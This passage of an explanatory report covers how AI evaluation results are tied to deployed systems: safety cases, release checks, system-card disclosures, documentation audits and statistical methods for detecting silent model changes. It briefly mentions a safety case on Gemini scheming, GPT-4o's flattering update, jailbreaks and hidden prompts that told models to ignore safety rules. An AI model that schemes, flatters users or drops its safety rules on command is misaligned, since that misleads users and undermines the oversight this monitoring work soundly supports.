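| Left to separate safety cases | Misuse by people, and the agent's honest mistakes |
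| After any update | The agent can propose code but can't merge it until RobotCorp has validated the new version |

Testing alone could not support this claim, because by the formula above RobotCorp would need about 30,000 three-month periods without harm, or 7,500 years. A safety case instead divides the risk among possible causes and argues about the defences against each. The draft allocates half of the 1 in 10,000 risk to harm from human malice and half to everything else. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that nothing yet justifies the 1 in 10,000 target and that RobotCorp would still have to gather most of the evidence. The draft is a good model of how to word a claim, but it provides no evidence that such an agent is safe.

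Real safety cases can be vaguer. Google DeepMind published one arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the case's clear argument, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" included tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They had to choose their own definition of severe harm because the case didn't give one, and they criticised it for not including a sub-argument on what would make it invalid. Someone deciding whether to deploy a later Gemini model would struggle to tell whether the argument still applied.

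Safety cases also record reasons for doubt, which engineers call *defeaters*. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording which component and operating conditions each defeater concerns. If the pharmacy had linked the defeater "the retriever may miss the kidney warning" to its index, it would know to revisit that doubt whenever it rebuilt the index.

A company that builds on someone else's model needs some of this information from the provider. Barrett and colleagues want providers to publish the conditions under which their safety results hold for an identified configuration, as suppliers of safety-critical parts do in other industries. They report that developers of frontier models don't currently do this.

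### Dynamic safety cases

A conventional safety case assumes that the system stays the same between reviews. Proposals for *dynamic* safety cases aim to keep the argument current as the system changes. One proposal by Cârlan and colleagues, as described by Lee, Zhu and colleagues, connects claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators. When an indicator leaves its agreed range, somebody has to revisit the claims that depend on it.

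The pharmacy could grade 1,000 random conversations every month. Its safety case could state that the top claim lapses if pharmacists confirm dangerous advice in more than two of them, or if any entry in the system record changes. The pharmacy would have to set both conditions in advance, because a team that has just seen three failures will be tempted to decide that three is acceptable.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues also offer a pattern for updates. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The supporting arguments are that the developer followed a change procedure, that tests found no statistically significant decline, and that the indicators stayed within range. The argument from test results is weak when the test is small.

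Of the 112 studies that Lee, Zhu and colleagues reviewed, at most 10% connected a safety case's claims to monitoring after release. A dynamic safety case is limited by its measurements. If the pharmacy grades only conversations in English, its indicators will look healthy even if the assistant does badly in Polish.

### Are narrow claims any use?

A manager deciding whether to keep the assistant next year may find the pharmacy's claim frustrating, because it covers twelve days in November and she needs to know about next year's customers. Every decision concerns the future, so a claim limited to the tested cases seems to leave out the only information she wanted.

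She is right that the narrow claim isn't enough. But if the pharmacy publishes only "the assistant is safe", it has still extrapolated from those twelve days, and she can't see how far or why. The pharmacy would do better to publish the narrow claim and then argue for each step beyond it. Suppose she wants to use the new leaflets, keep the assistant running until February, and add Ukrainian to the app.

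| Step beyond the evidence | Reason to expect a similar result | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The December leaflets | 209 of the 240 test questions retrieve the same passages as before | Good for those 209, while the other 31 need a new test |
| The same configuration in February | The model's name and the hashed files haven't changed | Fair, because five entries are unknown and winter customers may ask different questions |
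| Ukrainian | The assistant did well in four other languages | Poor, because the effect of language varies so much between models |

Lee, Zhu and colleagues allow a safety case to argue from similarity to another system if it justifies the similarity, but they warn that the argument weakens as the systems diverge. Their example is a diagnostic tool that has the same model and data checks as one hospitals have used safely for two years, and differs only in its interface. That argument needs more support than they give it, because Encarnación and colleagues got different answers from GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT than through the API.

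The conclusion of their own case study also goes further than its evidence. A government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of suppliers' bids with GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic bids, reviews were inconsistent 2.8% of the time with the AI and 3.0% without it, and the study concludes that the new process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. If those percentages are shares of the bids, the difference is less than one bid. Two reviewers can also agree perfectly and both be unfair. The results support a claim about consistency on synthetic bids, and any claim about fairness needs a separate argument.

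Laying out the steps lets the manager decide on each one separately. She could approve the leaflets once the assistant passes the 31 questions, and continue into February with a fresh sample each month. For Ukrainian, she could have a pharmacist check every answer until the pharmacy has graded 1,000 conversations.

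## Checking that the released system is the tested one

In all her decisions, the manager assumes that customers will get the assistant her team tested. The pharmacy can check this just before release, while it can still hold the new version back.

### The release check

A *build* is a packaged copy of everything the pharmacy controls: the system prompt, settings, harness, filter rules, leaflets and index. The check has seven steps:

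1. Build once. Package the files, make them read-only and compute the system identifier.
2. Test that build, with the kind of account and the region that customers will have.
3. Release the same build. Someone who builds again from the same source code may get a newer software library or a different index. Passwords and server addresses have to differ between the test server and the live one, so keep them outside the build and list them.
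4. Make a second system record from the live system. The server should hash the files it has loaded, and the tester should copy the model's name from a real response. A record copied from the release plan would match even if the release went wrong.
5. Compare the two records field by field.
6. Explain each difference in writing. Test again if the explanation doesn't rule out an effect on the result.
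7. If a difference remains unexplained, block the release. A tester who has no power to block it should narrow the claim to the build they tested.

Suppose that in February 2027 the pharmacy tests a build with a new system prompt, then installs it on a live server that customers can't reach yet. These are the entries that differ or that nobody can compare:

| Field | Tested build | Live server | What the team finds | Decision |
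|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings | `5e0b6a31` | `91d47c0e` | An old settings file limits answers to 400 tokens instead of 600 | Fix it and compare again |
| Index | `a07e93d5` | `3d61f8aa` | The server has November's index, from before the leaflet update | Install the new index and compare again |
| Region | EU endpoint | EU and UK endpoints | The live server sends overflow traffic to the UK | Test the UK endpoint too, or claim only the EU |
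| Pharmacy's safeguard | `70fe24c9` | `d2981b47` | Nobody knows why it differs | Block the release |
| Provider's safeguard | unknown | unknown | Nobody outside the provider can compare them | Ask the provider, and state the gap in the claim |

The team could quickly identify the wrong index because its digest was in November's record. The last row is easy to misread because its two "unknown" entries look like a match.

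*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a release platform for guardrails, which are filters that detect attacks on language models. Nobody can alter a version of a detector once it is on the platform. Several versions run side by side, and a central program sends each customer's requests to one of them, so the team can try a new version on real traffic and return to the old one immediately. Routing matters a lot in this design because a customer can get the wrong version even when every version is intact. Engineers can also patch the surrounding software without waiting for slow detection tests, on the assumption that a patch can't affect existing detectors. The release check should test that assumption, since Claude Code's caching bug came from an update to the software around an unchanged model.

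Step 6 may require a new test, and a higher overall score on that test isn't always enough. *SURE*, by Han, Jung and Lee, proposes comparing the old and new versions question by question, using a fixed set of safety questions and a grading policy declared in advance, to decide whether to release, block or escalate. Suppose the pharmacy's old build passes 226 of 240 questions and the new one passes 228. Nine old failures could now pass while seven old passes now fail. That split could easily be chance, so it isn't evidence that the overall pass rate has changed. But a pharmacist should still read the seven new failures before customers can use the new build.

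### How developers describe the match

Companies that train models have a harder problem than the pharmacy, because training often continues during testing. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights from some point in training, and the tested checkpoint may not be the released one. The table compares five system cards: OpenAI's o1 card, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card.

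| Model | Date of card | What the developer tested | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | A near-final checkpoint for outside red teaming and severe risks, the release checkpoint for disallowed content | |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | A "near-final release checkpoint" for everything | |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | The final deployed checkpoint, unless otherwise stated | Outside testers had an early snapshot |
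| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | August 2026 | The August versions | Safety tests left out system-level safeguards |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | The final snapshots, unless otherwise specified | Outside testers had various versions, some without harmlessness training |

For o1, OpenAI described the changes made after testing as small improvements in following formats and instructions, and judged that the earlier results still applied. That may well be right, but readers have only OpenAI's judgement to rely on. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* presents a proof and experiments showing that tests of a model's visible answers can't guarantee good behaviour after a further update, though it doesn't show that small final changes often do harm. The simplest remedy is to rerun a sample of the near-final model's tests on the released checkpoint and publish both scores.

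In the Grok 4.20 and Fable 5.1 cards, it is the outside testers who may have used a different version from the one released. Readers may trust their results most because they don't work for the developer, but those results may describe a model the public never gets. This difference is fine for a claim about the most the model can do, because testing that calls for a version without harmlessness training.

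"Final checkpoint" also covers only the weights. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several, and xAI tested the single agent unless it stated otherwise. It gives no multi-agent results for AgentHarm, a test of malicious tasks, or for MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. MASK needs changes to the system prompt that would interfere with the agents' instructions. Results were mostly close where xAI tested both modes, but the multi-agent mode was more overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.26 compared with 0.19 for the single agent.

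The Grok 4 Fast card contradicts itself about the system prompt. In one passage, xAI writes that telling the model to be honest reduces deception and that it has implemented this measure. In another, it writes that the deployed prompt has no explicit instruction against deception. A field-by-field comparison of the tested and released systems would have revealed the contradiction. The instruction matters because, with reasoning on, the model gave dishonest answers to 47% of MASK questions without one and 21% with one.

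In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers. It reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had run their final safety tests on the released version. The comparison covered flagship models, so the xAI entry is about Grok 4 and doesn't conflict with the "near-final" wording for Grok 4 Fast. Testing the released version also doesn't show that the tests were good. For Z.ai, the institute found no mention of tests for cybersecurity, automated AI research or scheming.

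### Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT. ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, kept the earlier versions under the same names. A subscriber who used both ChatGPT and Codex that day could therefore have used two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the system card, OpenAI labels the versions July and August and says the August versions don't replace the July ones. It also ran new safety tests on the August versions instead of relying on the July results. A claim about "GPT-5.6 Sol" doesn't identify a single version across OpenAI's products, but adding the month shows which one the testers used. However, people quoting a score will probably leave the month out.

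OpenAI has used dates in this way before. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, compared the 15 August and 3 October versions of GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna among its cards.

A reader who has the right month should also check the settings. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those. But Plus and Pro subscribers got a slider for how much effort ChatGPT puts into an answer, and anyone who moves it up is no longer using the tested setting.

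The August Sol did significantly worse than ChatGPT's previous model in simulated conversations about self-harm. When OpenAI tried the model on live users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses. It released the model and promised to investigate the disagreement. Both results could be correct. The simulated users were adversarial and the cases deliberately hard, so a problem confined to such conversations might be too rare to show up in ordinary traffic. Until OpenAI explains the gap, anyone who cites the live result should also cite the simulated one.

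### The missing card for GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers only Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected in a LessWrong forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) ("SOTA" means state of the art). They had noticed the gap by accident while preparing a different evaluation, when Claude Opus 4.6 ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did noticeably better, and they could not find a system card to compare the result with.

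Mahajan and a co-author first treated Pro as a separate model. After a commenter pointed them to OpenAI's earlier documents, they added a correction saying that Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra software that makes several attempts and picks the best. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* had described GPT-5's Pro version as the thinking model with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". Mahajan and the co-author still want Pro tested separately, because it is more capable in risky fields and OpenAI sells it as a separate model at a much higher price.

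OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the post directly, but it has stated its position elsewhere. It called the GPT-5 thinking model's results "strong proxies" for Pro and didn't repeat most of the tests, except in biology, where the model was close to a risk threshold and parallel attempts could raise the score. OpenAI took the same view of GPT-5.5 Pro in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 release, and again tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could materially change the risk.

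How good a proxy the base model is depends on the claim. Suppose a single attempt at a difficult task succeeds 10% of the time. If Pro made eight independent attempts and always recognised a success, it would succeed

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$$

of the time. Real attempts resemble each other and Pro won't always pick the best, so the true figure would be lower, but a test of single attempts could badly understate what Pro can do. The effect on refusals depends on how Pro chooses. If each attempt gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and Pro picks at random, the rate stays at 1%. If it always preferred the harmful answer because it was more detailed, the rate could reach 7.7%.

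A commenter on the post defends OpenAI's approach by arguing that anyone can query the base model many times and have another model choose the best answer, so a sound safety test of the base model should already allow for that. This is a good argument if the testers did make that many attempts. If they didn't, the card supports a claim about Thinking, and a claim about Pro needs its own test or an explicit argument. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a more modest request when o3-pro came out without its own card in 2025. He said that if OpenAI skipped a full assessment because the results would have been similar, it should say so.

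### The Llama 4 variant on LMArena

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick. Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version" in its announcement, which Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*. That version was different from the model people could download.

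The experimental version ranked second on the leaderboard. The standard version had been added by 12 April and ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version tended to write longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters.

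Meta hadn't hidden the variant. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But readers couldn't tell from this that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model. Neighbouring models often had very close scores, so a fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality. The votes measured what people liked, but a safety score could mislead in the same way if a developer submitted an unusually cautious variant.

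Under the policy that LMArena (2025) published that May, the leaderboard lists only models that the public can use. Developers can test unreleased models only anonymously, and they get the results privately. A company that hosts somebody else's model must keep the version the same while it is listed. The policy has no such rule for a developer that hosts its own model, so an alias could move to a new snapshot and keep its old votes. Developers may also recommend a system prompt for the test, and people who use the model elsewhere may not have that prompt.

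### Two audits of public documentation

These cases became known because someone noticed a discrepancy. Abraham and Bucknall looked for the missing links systematically with their Silent Updates Scorecard, which has 29 questions about what an outsider can find out. One rater answered them for nine developers using public documents and ordinary API access, and answered four further questions for seven hosting companies. The rater saved the source, date and exact passage used for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores.

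| What an outsider can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot used in the safety tests | 1 of 9, in part |
| A link from a served response to the evaluation of that system | 0 of 9 |
| A content policy tied to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |

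Seven of the developers also run a chatbot, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI gives detailed results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main` but doesn't state which dated snapshot produced them. Developers call `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and an outsider can't check whether that is the system OpenAI tested. This also limits the usefulness of the Future of Life Institute's finding about GPT-5.

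Anthropic only partly shows that the model it tested is the one it released. It states that it tested the final snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, which has a fixed name in the API. But some of its scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest score is sensible for setting an upper limit on danger, though the released model may not have produced that score.

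The zero for linking responses to evaluations is debatable. Under the scoring guide, the test is whether an outsider can map the served model to a published evaluation using public information. Anthropic arguably passes, since a developer can look up the fixed name in the system card. But when Abraham and Bucknall explain the zero, they ask for proof that the served weights, prompt and classifiers are the tested ones. No company could provide that through better documentation alone. It would need something like hardware attestation, which can prove what a server is running.

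The scorecard has other limits. It had only one rater, so we don't know how often a second would have disagreed. Parts of Meta's API were behind a waiting list. A low score means only that outsiders can't find the information, so a company might do careful release checks and still get zero. Abraham and Bucknall also count six of the nine developers as restricting outside benchmarking in their terms of service, but only Cohere does so explicitly. The other five prohibit building competing products, a ban they could stretch to cover benchmarking but might not.

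*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a second audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, checked the public documentation of seven developers and six hosting companies for a complete chain of custody. This required a versioned name for the tested system, a version that users can see through the API, and a clear account of when a change leads to new tests or narrows an earlier claim. None of the 13 companies met all three requirements. Because there are few large providers, the two audits probably cover many of the same companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent samples would be.

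The ICML study also tested behaviour in four small probes:

| What the probe examined | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|
| Safety responses that redirect the user without refusing | The model may handle some requests this way by design |
| DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints | Precision, software, filters or hidden prompts |
| One deployment in several languages | A frozen model can also behave differently by language |
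| Repeated prompts over 30 days at deterministic settings | An update, or the effect of other customers' traffic |

The study found that behaviour could vary with the type of response, the endpoint, the language and time, but that nobody could cleanly attribute the variation to a cause. The right-hand column lists possibilities, not findings. Variation between languages is not by itself evidence of a mismatch. The endpoint probe is more relevant, because a user who reads a safety result for DeepSeek V3 may well get the model from a different host from the one tested.

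*The name is not the model*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes a similar problem with Gemini. Two routes to the model reported the same version but behaved differently. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that wasn't in the logged prompt, which never happened on the other route. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer may have added it, and a customer can't tell which. A release check that compared only version names would have passed both routes.

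### Checking a match without publishing the contents

Companies could close much of this gap by publishing complete system records, but attackers would read them too. This objection is strongest for filters, because an attacker with a copy of one could try thousands of wordings on their own computer without the provider seeing the failed attempts. It is weaker for system prompts. xAI publishes those of its consumer products, so a reader could check whether one includes an instruction for Grok to be honest. Even so, a prompt that lists forbidden topics in detail might give an attacker useful hints.

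Digests let outsiders check whether the released files match the tested ones without seeing their contents. The developer can publish a digest of each secret file with the test results, and another of the live server's copy at release, adding the same random string to the file before computing each digest.

Outsiders have to trust that the second digest came from the live server, because a careless or dishonest company could publish the first one again. Replicate's version identifiers have the same weakness. The digest still commits the company to one file, because if a regulator later demands the tested file, a different one won't match.

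A trusted auditor with access to the servers can compute both digests and publish only whether they match. If they differ, the auditor can read the files and may find that only a date in the prompt has changed. An audit costs more, and the auditor has to be independent enough for outsiders to believe the result.

For the pharmacy, an auditor at its model provider could write:

> The provider's content filter, routing rules and serving software on the EU endpoint were identical on 10 and 17 February 2027. The auditor computed their digests on the provider's servers and has not published the contents.

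If the pharmacy ran its test on the 10th and released the assistant on the 17th, it could treat three of its five unknown entries as the same on both dates without learning any of the filter's rules. The provider could still change the filter after the release.

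## Detecting changes nobody announced

The auditor's statement covers the provider's files on two days in February. On every other day, the pharmacy can check for changes only by looking at the answers it gets.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early attempt to measure such changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the study, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

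The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. It reported a test on 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own.

| Correct answers from GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
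| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The March score of 84% may not reflect real skill. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in the tested range, 1,000 to 20,000, end in an even digit or a 5, so someone who checked only the last digit and called everything else prime would also score about 84%. The critics left out composites with small factors, which is probably why the March version did so badly on their test.

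The scoring of the programming questions caused a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the June version scored 70%, up from 52% for the earlier version.

The critics mainly argued that a model's behaviour can change a lot while its abilities stay the same. A safety claim depends on behaviour as well as abilities. GPT-4 directly answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5 in June. With a popular jailbreak added, it answered 78 in March and 31 in June. GPT-3.5 went from 2 to 8 without the jailbreak, which could be chance.

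Chen and colleagues also checked how much answers vary when nothing has changed. When they ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, 2.8% of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed. Any method of detecting changes needs a comparison like this. The study didn't detect an unannounced update, because OpenAI offered the two versions separately under dated names.

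### Watching the first token

The simplest way to monitor a model is to repeat a fixed set of questions, but this gets expensive. DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days. Checking whether a new answer exactly matches a saved one is cheaper but doesn't work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to several hosts and to their own copies of two models, with the models set to always choose the most probable token. The hosts' outputs never exactly matched those of the local copies.

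Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, get more information from a much shorter answer. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its likeliest tokens. The method has four steps:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with its log probabilities. Repeat this, for example ten times.
2. Do the same later.
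3. Average each token's log probability in each period, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
4. Shuffle the responses between the two periods many times and recalculate the difference. If shuffling rarely gives a difference as large as the real one, the model or its serving has probably changed.

The researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five small models by further training, removing weights or adding noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one (0.5 is guessing). Log probability tracking scored 0.915, and 100 repeated algebra questions scored 0.878. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, so it isn't clear which is more accurate. At GPT-4.1's prices, taking one sample an hour for a year would cost $0.14 for log probability tracking with the letter "x" and $332 for the algebra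 questions. Log probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary further training, but it had difficulty detecting LoRA, a lighter kind of training that changes the weights much less.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights. They don't know how many were real. Two of the four providers they contacted didn't reply, and the other two wouldn't give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. In at least one case, the decoded tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change to the tokenizer.

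One study found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, including a dated GPT-4o snapshot. Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 backend fingerprints for that snapshot. The two studies covered different months, but together they suggest that many backend changes barely affect what a model writes.

Only 23% of the responding endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that needs only the output text. The tester sends many random short inputs, three times each, at the lowest temperature the API allows. Most inputs give the same first token every time. The tester keeps the inputs whose first token varies, because two tokens must be almost equally likely for those inputs. The tester then samples these inputs repeatedly to learn which first tokens appear.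 If the mix of tokens later changes, the model has probably changed.

Near-ties are useful because a low temperature magnifies small differences. If two tokens' scores differ by $\Delta$ and the temperature is $T$, the ratio of their probabilities is $e^{\Delta/T}$. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied, and an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.2%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.002, it rises to 99.3%.

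B3IT could be set up with fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the 131 endpoints tested. It was about as accurate as methods that use log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods. It needs control over the temperature, so it probably won't work on models that don't allow this, such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Comparing whole answers

Other methods can check whether a host is serving the model it advertises. In Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, the tester sends a set of prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. The test then counts how many positions match in each pair of answers to the same prompt. If $k$ is that count, $P$ is the trusted copy and $Q$ is the API, the distance between them is

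$$\text{E}[k(P,P')] + \text{E}[k(Q,Q')] - 2\,\text{E}[k(P,Q)]$$

where E means the average over pairs. Suppose two answers from the same source match in 12 of 50 positions on average. If answers from different sources also match in 12, the distance is $12 + 12 - 24 = 0$. If they match in only 9, it is 6. Simulating the test with two samples from the trusted copy shows how large a distance chance alone produces.

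With 25 prompts, the test detected the typical quantised or watermarked model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. At the 1% false-alarm level they used, about 0.3 false alarms would be expected. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test.

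A test may flag an endpoint because of a trivial difference. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the model equality test flagged one host every time because the host left out the space at the start of each answer. After they put the space back, the test flagged the host 21% of the time.

A rank-based test needs only one answer from the API for each prompt. The tester generates 100 answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the model, then uses that copy to score all 101 answers by how predictable their tokens are. If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so the ranks should spread evenly over 100 prompts. If they cluster, the models probably differ.

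The test is harder to evade because its prompts can be ordinary user requests and none has to be repeated. It was good at detecting hidden prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules. It was worse at detecting models quantized to 4 bits, and it flagged 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral about as rarely as it would flag the original models.

A host can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of answers came from a quantised copy, the model equality test did no better than chance. API-TAIL, by Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, looks for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. For each answer, the tester runs the advertised model's weights and calculates

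$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t - H_t\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is how surprising token $t$ was to the model at temperature $T$, $H_t$ is how surprising a token should be on average at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. Honest hosts use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the tester picks the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the host if there are more than honest set-ups usually produce.

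API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared honest. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, API-TAIL had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 cases. It did worst when Qwen3.6-27B stood in for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. When the substitute's long answers came from the developer's own platform, API-TAIL detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers.

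Mei and colleagues also report that the two older tests had no power against 10% substitution, but they had recalibrated those tests to accept everything that API-TAIL is designed to accept as honest, including 4-bit weights and a default system prompt. Accepting such changes is reasonable when the goal is to catch a host that sells one model as another. But they include some of the changes that matter most for a safety claim, so passing API-TAIL doesn't show that the tested configuration is still in place.

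| Method | Needs log probabilities? | Needs a trusted copy of the weights? | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Yes | No | $0.14 a year for one request an hour |
| B3IT | No | No | One-thirtieth of earlier text-only methods |
| Model equality testing | No | Only to check a host against the original model | Under $1 per audit |
| Rank-based uniformity test | No | Yes | 100 API answers and 10,000 local ones |
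| API-TAIL | No | Yes | Under $0.16 and 2 to 8 minutes on one processor |

The pharmacy can't get Heron-3's weights, so it can't use the last two. It can still compare Heron-3's current answers with its answers from November.

### A different model may be just as safe

None of these five methods measures safety. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their programming scores, which don't measure safety either. A harmless change in style could produce a large distance, and the distance could be small even if an endpoint had become willing to give out information about lethal doses.

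The cheapest methods can also miss a safety change. If the provider removes a filter that blocks only dangerous requests, the model will respond to the prompt "x" exactly as before. Chauvin and colleagues recommend log probability tracking as a first check, followed by a fuller investigation when it raises an alarm. This is sensible, but the pharmacy should also repeat its safety questions on a fixed schedule, even if there has been no alarm.

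A provider could also deliberately defeat fixed probes. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that tunes an updated system to give the old answers to the probes it expects. Cai and colleagues describe one that recognises benchmark questions and sends them to the genuine model. Testers can make this harder by keeping some probes private and wording them like ordinary requests.

### How many probes to send

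Suppose the pharmacy has a set of requests that its assistant should refuse, such as requests for a lethal dose, and the assistant correctly refuses 98% of them. The pharmacy wants an 80% chance of noticing if this falls to 95%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, the number of probes it needs in each period is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0196 + 0.0475)}{0.03^2} \approx 585$$

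The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A fall of three points means the assistant answers two and a half times as many dangerous requests as before. The 585 probes have to be independent, so 59 requests asked ten times each are not enough.

The probes also measure only refusals. They would probably have missed the flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update.

### Avoiding false alarms

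If the pharmacy runs this test every day at the 5% level, it should expect $365 \times 0.05 \approx 18$ false alarms in a year when nothing changes. After a few false alarms, staff will probably start to ignore them. They may also come in runs, because the test compares each day's result with the same baseline. If the assistant did unusually well on the baseline day, ordinary results will look like declines for months.

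The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole year to about 5% at most, and it works even if the tests share a baseline. Gao and colleagues used the same correction when they combined results from three sets of prompts. But a stricter test needs more probes to keep the same power:

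| Schedule | False-alarm level per test | Probes per test | Probes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, uncorrected | 5% | 585 | about 4,100 |
| Daily, corrected | 0.014% | about 1,600 | about 11,300 |
| Weekly, corrected | 0.096% | about 1,300 | about 1,300 |

For the pharmacy, the corrected weekly test is probably the best of these. It needs less than a third as many probes as the uncorrected daily test, though a fall in refusals could go unnoticed for a week.

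Another option is to repeat the test with fresh probes after each alarm and act only if the second test also raises an alarm. If the two tests are independent, this cuts false alarms to about $365 \times 0.05^2 \approx 0.9$ a year. They are nearly independent only if the baseline is much larger than the daily sample. The chance of catching a real fall on any one day drops from 80% to 64%, but a lasting fall is tested again each day, so the chance of catching it within three days is about 95%.

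Chauvin and colleagues needed a much stricter rule because their observations totaled nearly 43 years across all endpoints. With hourly comparisons, a 5% level would have produced about 19,000 false alarms. They reported a change only if the difference was above a fixed minimum and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. This rule will miss some small changes.

They also suggest trying CUSUM, a method from 1950s quality control that adds up small signs of trouble over several days. Suppose the pharmacy sends 100 probes a day, so it expects two failures when all is well and five after the fall it fears. It picks a number in between, say 3.5, and keeps a running total:

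$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - 3.5)$$

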